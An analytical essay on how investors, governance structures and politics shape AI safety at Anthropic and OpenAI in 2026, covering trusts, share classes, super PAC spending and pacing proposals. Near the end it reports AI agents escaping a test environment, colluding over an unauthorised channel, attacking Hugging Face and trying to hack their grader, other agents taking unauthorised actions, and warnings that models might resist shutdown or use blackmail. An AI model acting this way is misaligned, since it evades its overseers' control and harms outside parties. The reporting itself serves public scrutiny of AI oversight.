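In December 2025, two years after the RIL pledge, three organisations that promote responsible investment released a due diligence toolkit to try to change the questions investors ask. Project Liberty Institute worked on it with two investor networks, Reframe Venture and ImpactVC. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) describes a set of questions, adapted to a company's sector and stage, that a fund can add to its existing checks.

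The toolkit's questions cover a company's strengths, blind spots, data and suppliers, and hidden problems that may be building up in its technology or management. Suppose a start-up sells a medical assistant that runs on another company's model. An investor using the toolkit would want to know what happens if the supplier changes the model or raises its price, and whether the start-up would still control its patients' data. These questions are useful for a company that builds on AI. A frontier developer raises different ones, such as whether its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. The toolkit's stated focus on user agency, trust and dependence on suppliers does not lead investors to ask about such risks.

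The organisers called the toolkit the first practical framework designed specifically for venture capital investment. RIL might dispute that, since its earlier protocol was also for investors. Paul Fehlinger, a director at the institute, said that AI was moving faster than existing diligence. His remark and the organisers' claim are modest signs that RIL's protocol had not become part of ordinary practice.

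The same organisations surveyed 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026, and interviewed 30 venture investors and limited partners. Limited partners are the pension funds, foundations and other institutions that invest in venture funds. The survey covered how well funds could check an AI company, how they judged its data and its dependence on other firms' models, how well they understood regulation, what obstacles they faced, and what their limited partners expected.

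*Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that more than 90% of respondents saw major investment opportunities in AI infrastructure built on responsible design, such as tools for assurance and governance. About 73% thought companies with better data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, as did 83% of investors with over five years' experience.

The 73% represents about 41 of the 56 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so the higher figure for experienced investors could easily be due to chance. This sample was not random, because the organisers distributed the survey through two networks that investors join because they care about responsible or socially useful investment. Reframe Venture's network alone had some 500 venture investors, and those who answered were probably the most interested.

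Self-reported answers can show what these investors believe, or at least what they are willing to tell an organisation that promotes responsible AI, but not what they do when a promising company has poor safeguards. The headline question was also about making money from safety products. An investor could see an excellent market in testing software and still fund a developer that refuses to be tested, without contradicting any answer in the survey.

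Limited partners could hold a venture fund to a promise because the fund depends on them for its next round of money. Fehlinger reports that the organisers of a related programme had talked to more than 80 limited partners, with over $6 trillion under management. These institutions had not agreed to withhold any of that money from a careless developer.

### Terms that can bind

Investors have several tools that are stronger than a pledge. The simplest is a funding contract under which the investor pays in stages, and the company gets the next payment only if it has done what it promised. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic already has an agreement of this kind with the chip maker AMD. AMD committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as deliveries and deployment of AMD's chips reached set milestones.

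The milestones in Zinner's account concern the delivery of equipment, but an investor could tie a payment to safety in the same way, for instance by releasing the money once an external evaluator had confirmed that a new model's safeguards worked. Such a condition would weaken as the company grew richer. In June 2026 Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could have refused AMD's $5 billion without much trouble. The investor could also waive the condition, so it would protect the public only as long as the investor wanted it to.

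A board seat lets an investor's nominee vote on major decisions and see the company from inside. But one director out of seven can be outvoted, and directors owe duties to the company as well as to whoever chose them. Information rights require a company to give an investor certain reports or advance notice of certain steps. These rights help the investor detect a broken commitment, but the investor can penalize the company only if it can also vote, sue or stop paying.

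Share classes and charters go further because they stay in force when the investors change. A company can create a class of stock with the right to elect certain directors, and write into its charter that nobody may remove this right without the consent of the holders of that stock. Anthropic has done this for a body with no financial stake in the company.

### How Anthropic's Trust elects directors

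The Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees with experience in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted the trustees to have no financial interest in its success. In 2023 Anthropic created a class of stock, Class T, for the Trust alone. It pays no dividends and exists to let the trustees choose directors. Under the original plan, they would choose a few directors at first and a majority later.

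The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They do not run the company. They cannot forbid the release of a model they think is too dangerous, or dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They can advise the board and, if that fails, replace the directors they elected. The new directors could then vote to delay the model or replace the chief executive, but the model may be released before that happens.

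The Trust also needs to fill its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an October 2026 post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as it stood before the listing. Ordinary shareholders elected two of the seven directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Holders of preferred stock, the class that private investors usually buy, elected one. The Trust could elect four, but one of them had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. While that seat was empty, the Trust lacked a voting majority, because the board had three Trust directors and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

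According to loops, Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. These notices are probably as important as the votes, since trustees who learn of a transfer afterwards can do little about it.

### How stockholders can override it

Stockholders can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent if a supermajority agrees. The required share rises over time as the technology becomes more powerful. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who worked on the arrangement, describes this power as a failsafe that protects stockholders from the trustees.

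*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If a few large investors could reach the threshold together, the trustees would know that they might lose their powers the first time they used them. They might then avoid any decision that would cost investors a lot of money, and nobody would see that the override had influenced them.

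The answer depends on who holds the votes and how high the threshold is. In October 2026 the trust agreement was still unpublished, as was a voting agreement that loops suggests might restrict which directors the trustees can choose. The public charter looked stronger because it gave stockholders no power to override the Trust and required the Trust's consent to convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares. But protecting the trustees' stock is of limited use if another document lets stockholders rewrite the trustees' powers, as loops presumed the trust agreement did.

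When Anthropic filed confidentially in June to go public, Fortune (2026) called the investors' power a "kill switch". According to a paper that Fortune discussed, Anthropic's structure is still better than OpenAI's, but Anthropic has not resolved the tension between mission and profit.

### What survived the listing

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the Trust kept its right to elect four of the seven directors, though one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement. Investors lost the seat that preferred stockholders had filled. Shareholders with general voting rights now elect the other three directors together, and the founders hold most of those votes.

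Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of the draft prospectuses, shows that Anthropic added the founders' voting majority after the first draft, which had only the Trust. A later draft introduced a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote, owned by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders. This brought the number of stock classes to five.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
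|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F | The co-founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None on general matters, unless the law requires it | Yes |

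The founders' 50.1% of the vote does not shrink when Anthropic issues new shares, because the voting weight of the Class F share adjusts. Each founder has one vote on how to vote that share. If they can't form a majority, its votes generally split in the same proportion as those of the Class A holders, so public investors would then decide. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that the privilege begins to lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, the company takes back the share without payment, and the Trust normally keeps its own rights.

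Unlike the trustees, the founders also have a great deal of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million Class A shares for each founder, including some stock options. At the offer price of $83, that many shares would be worth about $20 billion. A delay that cut the share price by a tenth would cost each founder up to $2 billion on paper. They have said that the mission comes first, and they may accept such a loss, but their voting control does not remove the financial pressure on safety decisions.

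It may also give them some power over the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders, together with the employees' Class E shares, to overrule the Trust. On that reading, insiders now have the kind of override that investors had before. The Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity, which probably gives more weight to employees who care about the company's mission, though they still work for the company the Trust is meant to check.

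Anthropic also used its new status in a way that brings management closer to the Trust. Because the Trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations and governance committee. Trustees must notify this committee before they appoint a new trustee, so Amodei will hear about candidates in advance, though the committee has no known veto.

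The board has a safety and risk committee. At the time of the filing, its two members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust appointed both to the board. In thezvi's view, the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Experience of running large organisations helps a board resist a chief executive, but it is less useful for judging whether a test result is alarming.

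### What ordinary shareholders can do

Institutional shareholders can put proposals on AI safety to a vote at listed companies, for example to demand a report on dangerous capabilities. In the United States, such proposals are usually advisory even when they pass. At Anthropic they can't pass against the founders' wishes, because the Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote and all the Class A shares together carry 49.9%. Amazon and Google, which owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the listing, have no general vote. Strong support for a proposal would still embarrass management, which may sometimes be enough to make it act.

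Anthropic's listing made it easier for shareholders to enforce its duties as a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this requirement. They need $2 million worth of shares in a listed company, compared with 2% of the shares in a private one, which would have been $30 billion worth at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the sale.

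Shareholders would find such a case hard to win. Delaware law protects a board's decision about how to balance competing interests if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and chose something that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved. A board that released a risky model after reading a safety report would usually meet that standard. People the model might harm cannot sue under this rule unless they own shares.

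### OpenAI's bargain with two states

OpenAI's safety terms come instead from undertakings it gave to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. It gave these undertakings before completing a reorganisation in October 2025 that let investors hold ordinary shares. OpenAI needed both officials not to object, because it started as a non-profit and they supervise charities in their states.

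The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The foundation has a special right to appoint all of the company's directors and to remove them at any time, so it doesn't need a majority of the shares to control the board. Anthropic's Trust, by comparison, chooses four of that company's seven directors.

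OpenAI also agreed to keep its Safety and Security Committee within the foundation. The committee reviews the company's safety practices and can require changes, including halting a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power is more direct than that of the Anthropic trustees, who would have to change the board first and hope that the new directors acted in time.

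Under another undertaking, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to weigh both. A director who wanted to stop a launch could therefore cite an explicit duty, and would not have to argue that the delay was good for the business in the long run.

The main weakness is that largely the same people run both organisations. At the time of the reorganisation, nearly every director of the foundation also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, was the exception, though he could attend the company's board meetings as an observer. Directors who have approved a launch on one board are unlikely to overrule that decision on the other, so much depends on Kolter's committee and on whether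 it learns of a problem early enough.

The attorneys general can enforce these terms from outside the company, while Anthropic's Trust has no outside enforcer. OpenAI must notify them of significant changes to its governance, and its board cannot cancel the undertakings by a vote. OpenAI can still ask for easier terms. A commentator told Fortune that if the structure hindered a listing at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the two officials to modify the agreement. They would then have to decide whether to keep a safety rule that was hurting one of the most valuable companies in their states.

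### Did investors want these terms?

Most of the evidence suggests that investors accepted the safety terms as a condition of investing. Anthropic describes the Trust as its own design, whereas the stockholders' override protects investors from the Trust. The preferred stockholders also had their own director. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required either that director or 61% of the board to approve certain decisions listed in a secret agreement.

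The company also proposed the founders' voting majority. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve it. Shareholders gave up influence over a company whose prospectus warned that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Public investors then paid $83 a share on the same terms. Their purchase is consistent with believing either that caution would protect their money or that the company would rarely choose caution over growth.

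The best-known condition an investor has placed on funding for OpenAI concerned the company's legal structure. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, agreed in 2025 to provide up to $30 billion, but could cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to complete its reorganisation by the end of the year. Investors can evidently set precise, binding terms when they want to. The foundation's safety powers, by contrast, came from the negotiations with the attorneys general.

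Unpublished contracts could include safety terms that would change this account. Anthropic's investors' rights agreement is private, and an investor may have asked for safety reports or a right to question the company about its tests. An investor with such a right would have little reason to hide it, since a promise to monitor safety would please its own limited partners. But if it disclosed the right, it might also have to reveal how it responded to bad reports.

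## Why do the same firms and investors campaign for growth?

Some companies and investors that promise caution also pay to elect the politicians who will decide how strictly to regulate AI. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, most of this money went through two rival networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed candidates friendly to the industry. Public First, which got about half its money from Anthropic, backed candidates who wanted stricter rules.

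### The election money

The fundraising totals below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which draws partly on federal election records. The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report that uses Public First's own figure for its spending.

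| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Primary of Alex Bores in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

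Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copied the methods of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. A non-profit arm can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) compares the network's own total of $125 million for the second half of 2025 with the main committee's official filing, which showed $50.3 million raised directly. Andreessen and Horowitz, who run the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each that year, and the Brockmans gave $25 million between them.

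Meta went its own way. In 2025 it set up separate committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, to support candidates for state office.

The two large networks both want some regulation. Leading the Future wants one federal rule that would override state laws. Its co-strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News, in *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, that its candidates "understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". Public First wants stricter rules, and its winning candidates included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado.

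A single federal rule could be strict or require almost nothing, so a donor who supports one may want a lot of regulation or very little. Leading the Future's choice of opponents is more informative. Bores wrote New York's AI law, and the network spent $8 million to keep him out of Congress. If Congress overrode state laws like his and put little in their place, developers would have fewer duties than before. The network could show that it wants a real national standard by backing a bill with specific testing duties, or a candidate who had written one.

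Election results are a poor measure of what the money bought. Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races, but many ran in safe seats. It spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina. In the Bores race, Public First outspent its rival by almost two to one and still lost. Both networks put most of their effort into the primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, according to an analysis by The Intercept, as reported by HR NEWS. By then, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, which made open support from the industry a liability.

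### What Anthropic told its shareholders

In the prospectus it published in October 2026, Anthropic described the financial pressure on a frontier developer and devoted 93 of the 335 pages to risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes warnings that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation. In a September draft seen by Reuters, Anthropic also conceded that its models' awareness of being tested limits how well it can judge their safety.

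These warnings are weak evidence of sincerity, because a company that sells shares has to disclose serious risks, and a full list makes it harder for shareholders to sue if one of those risks comes true. Anthropic was less open about what it spends on prevention. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes that in the draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no figure. Anthropic had said separately that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

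Anthropic disclosed that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. During a six-month pause, many customers would keep using the older model unless a rival offered something better or cheaper, so the pause would cost Anthropic less than 80% of its sales. The damage from a delay therefore depends mostly on whether rivals delay too. Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful competitors.

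Competing open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best paid models by about four months on average. If open-model developers kept up their pace, a six-week delay by the leading developers would use up about a third of that lead.

Anthropic's costs would not fall during a delay. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 times its annual sales at the early 2026 rate, and it must pay much of this even if it doesn't use the capacity. Its customers mostly pay only for what they use, and five of them supplied a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'* reports. Revenue in those months was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. The contracts look affordable if that growth continues, but very dangerous for the company if it stops.

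In one of the largest contracts, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business and the maker of the Grok models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Musk's company therefore profits when Anthropic grows, even though the two compete for customers.

Investors still bought Anthropic's shares. The company sold them at $83 on 18 November, raising $81.3 billion, and they opened the next day at $111.50, which valued it at about $2 trillion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Amodei promised at the time that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe: "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." At a valuation of about $2 trillion, though, shareholders are counting on years of fast growth, and a long delay would disappoint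 them.

### Investors who own several rivals

Venture firms used to avoid backing two competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic changed this by raising sums so large that they needed many of the same investors, according to *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. JPMorgan's growth-equity arm and the venture firm SV Angel own stakes in both. Sequoia and Altimeter, which had already backed OpenAI, were expected to join Anthropic's next round. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund which had backed OpenAI and xAI, was in talks to invest in Anthropic too.

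In theory, an investor like this should want a slower race. Someone with equal stakes in two developers cares about their combined earnings, which in the earlier payoff table are 6 if both hold back, 5 if only one races and 2 if both race. The shared owner therefore prefers that both hold back, although each firm on its own would rather race. But this depends on how much a firm earns by racing alone. If it earned 7, combined earnings would be highest with only one firm racing, and the shared owner would have no reason to slow that firm down.

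Most real owners hold minority stakes and cannot order a company to slow down. Some also sell to the companies they invest in. Nvidia had discussed investing in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would lose chip sales if they agreed to train fewer large models, and that loss could easily outweigh any gain on its shares in them.

Political donations also suggest that owning stakes in several AI labs does not make investors favour restraint. Ron Conway, the founder of SV Angel, gave money to Leading the Future while his firm owned parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and its founders are among the network's largest donors. These investors may expect lighter rules to benefit every lab. If so, owning several labs gives them more reason to campaign for growth, because their whole portfolio would gain.

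Founders worry more about leaks. A partner who sees one lab's plans might mention them to another lab, or use them to decide which lab to support. Some investors therefore assign different partners to competing companies and forbid them to share information. OpenAI gives certain financial data only to investors who have put in more than a set amount. Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital, both early OpenAI investors, have avoided the conflict by not investing in Anthropic. Bloomberg's report contains no example of a leak, though neither founders nor investors would have much reason to publicise one.

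If shared investors do pass secrets between labs, those secrets probably concern money and products. The day before Anthropic's listing, someone asked Altman whether his rival's approach was safe. "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing", he answered, according to TheWrap. He had a reason to cast doubt on a competitor that day, but his remark is consistent with the rest of the evidence, which gives no sign that shared investors slow the race or help the labs check one another's safety.

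### How markets and customers took the calls to slow down

On Monday, 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei called for slower development, a leading index of chip shares fell about 6% in early trading, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026). In Tokyo, SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost as much as 13.2%. The wider US market fell only slightly, with the S&P 500 closing down 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

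Investors had other bad news besides Amodei's essay. Oil was above $105 a barrel, inflation had risen, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. These worries can explain a general fall, but they do not easily explain why Nvidia dropped more than 3% while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, three of the biggest buyers of AI chips, rose.

Investors in AI do not all have the same interest in speed, and some of the industry's richest companies might benefit from a slowdown. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said that if progress slows, the big cloud companies can stop building data centres and collect revenue from the ones they have, which would raise their cash flow. Nvidia depends on continued construction. Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected Meta and other developers to use any pause by OpenAI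 and Anthropic to catch up.

Luria also doubted that a slowdown was coming, because no lab had announced a halt to training. The prices don't show whether other investors agreed, since a moderate fall in chip shares could mean that they expected a small slowdown or that they saw a slim chance of a large one.

There is less evidence about customers. According to the headline of Hornstein's newsletter for The Information, *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, the pledges alarmed some start-ups. Such customers can switch easily. On Vercel, a platform that lets software developers choose among many models, open models handled more than half the text in August, up from 13% in April. The September calls came too late to cause that shift, and Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there.

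Investors reacted more mildly to an actual delay than executives might have feared. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% that day, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. They were recovering from a slide the week before, and Reuters had reported that Anthropic was preparing an announcement about encryption, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, but it does suggest that they did not regard six weeks as a disaster.

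### Why OpenAI stayed private

In June, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, but in September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. He told Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, that it would be an "ill-advised moment" to list and that the company had a lot to do on safety and on working with governments. He argued that OpenAI should not have to answer to public shareholders while it made decisions on these issues.

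OpenAI's decision to delay its listing hurt the company by letting Anthropic raise $81.3 billion first, but it also had a commercial advantage. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* describes OpenAI as waiting until 2027 to see how the market received Anthropic. Both this motive and the wish to avoid pressure from public shareholders could be genuine. Altman has only postponed that pressure, because OpenAI still intends to list eventually. In the meantime, the company still has private investors who want a return.

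### Three explanations

A cynic would say that the safety talk is cover for growth. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and may persuade politicians to leave the details to the companies. On 2 September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was promoting new models whose safeguards would interrupt 85% fewer medical and biology questions. Ten days later, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Fewer interruptions might just mean fewer false alarms, which would be good for everyone, but Anthropic was still using them to sell its models.

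This explanation does not easily account for actions that cost money, since a firm that wanted only to appear cautious could have done something cheaper. Anthropic supplied about $40 million for candidates who wanted stricter regulation, and then delayed its own training. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had failed to meet its safety standards, as Arab News reports.

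Executives usually blame competition. They say they would like to slow down, but customers would switch to whichever company didn't. Anthropic's figures on revenue from new models support this, as does the advice it gave investors. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators (outside testers with continuing access inside the company) on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Its six-week delay went slightly further than that, although OpenAI had already announced delays.

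A company that seeks growth because of competition has reason to support a law that hurts it, provided the law hurts its rivals equally. Anthropic's plan depends on using its models to help build their successors, and thezvi notes that it expects to lose to its competitors if it fails. On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using its latest models to help build new ones. This is the best evidence that Anthropic calls for growth partly because of competition. Amodei also supported tighter limits on chip sales to China, but those would mainly hurt other companies.

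Competition is a poor excuse for all the pressure, though. Anthropic chose to sign the contracts that make a slowdown so expensive. It may have thought it had to sign them to keep up, but each developer that commits hundreds of billions of dollars gives itself and its suppliers another reason to oppose restraint later.

The election record is easiest to understand if the people in these coalitions disagree with each other. Brockman, OpenAI's president, paid for Leading the Future from his own fortune, and OpenAI is not among the network's known donors. Andreessen and Horowitz have consistently campaigned for growth, so their behaviour is not contradictory. Anthropic and Brockman helped to fund opposite sides of the Bores race while Anthropic and OpenAI, its closest rival, were discussing joint safety work.

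Brockman's motives are harder to determine. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* relays a New York Times report that he backed out of giving another $25 million in September. On 30 November he and Altman published an essay calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or decided that the network was a bad investment once voters turned against AI. His earlier donations are also consistent with wanting one strong federal law, if he expected the network's candidates to pass one.

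Private records could be better evidence than more speeches for telling these explanations apart. If the safety talk is cover, a company's lobbyists will try to remove the duties from a bill that its chief executive praises in public. If competition is the cause, the company will defend those duties as long as they apply to its rivals, and it will slow down when it gains a large lead. If people inside the company disagree, board minutes and internal messages should show executives arguing over the same bill or launch, and the company's position should shift when one of them leaves.

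## Can rival labs slow down together?

Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed training runs and product releases in 2026, and the leaders of both companies called on the industry to slow down. But the two companies have no publicly known pacing agreement, which is an agreement among competing developers to limit how fast they raise their models' capabilities. Each company chose its own pauses and can end them without asking the other.

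In June, Anthropic and OpenAI still disagreed about who should set the pace of AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development and promised to study how to make a slowdown credible. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must decide the rules and private companies should not do so alone.

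### The July break-in and the staff letter

In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

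Until then, people who warned that developers could lose control of their models had relied mostly on predictions and laboratory demonstrations. Now a leading developer's agents had attacked another company without anyone telling them to. In November, OpenAI's president told an audience that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August, TheWrap reports. That same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to contain its experimental systems. OpenAI disputes the allegation.

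In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its agents had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, in response, the company suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them. For several weeks it also suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns from rewards. Most of this training had resumed by 1 September. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks.

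That summer, employees of several labs also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for developers to coordinate the pace of AI development. Anthropic said the signatories included some of its senior leaders and many of its staff, according to Fortune (2026). The letter didn't commit any employer to act, but it made it harder for executives to claim that only outsiders wanted a slowdown. Anthropic promised to explain within weeks how it would contribute.

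Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the summer's pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and said companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent another incident.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned about the technology, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter was premature, because models at the time could not act as coherent agents or carry out cyberattacks. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes two developments that changed his mind. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He said this had begun across the industry.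 The other was the attack on Hugging Face, during which the agents also tried to hack the program grading them.

He proposed three steps, which Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists:

1. Developers admit embedded evaluators with employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

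The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News. Amodei argued for them by saying that Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators with laptops on the company's network could look for the omitted information themselves.

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing all models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

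Anthropic immediately and "unilaterally" committed to the first step, admitting evaluators. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Elon Musk supported Amodei's call, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also responded to it. But admitting evaluators does not by itself slow development. The second step included the limits on progress, which depended on other companies, and no developer promised to observe a particular limit.

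OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models later that month to improve safety and security, at what it later called a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. It also cancelled the release of the successor to its main model, GPT-6 Astra, after the successor did worse in safety tests. OpenAI said at the time that it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. No outside body had to confirm that they were good enough.

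### Who the labs have let in

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November METR published its findings, including that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. METR is the only outside assessor named in either account, and neither makes clear whether its staff have the badges and laptops Amodei described in September.

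OpenAI announced on 16 November that it was bringing in outside researchers, including teams from METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. TheWrap says they will independently evaluate the safety of OpenAI's models. That could mean the employee-like access Altman had promised to match, or only outside tests of finished models. OpenAI has clearly let evaluators in to some degree, but it is uncertain whether it has fully kept the September promise.

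An evaluator with API access can test how dangerous a model is, but can't see when a training run began or which model the company's researchers used last week. An embedded evaluator could check both, which would help verify a slowdown. Amodei compares the embedded arrangement to banking supervision, in which a regulator's staff work alongside the bank's, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But bank supervisors are backed by a regulator's legal powers. METR can report a problem as far as its terms allow, but no public account indicates that it has the power to stop a training run.

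### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

To slow down together, companies need something they can all measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and base shared safety standards on it.

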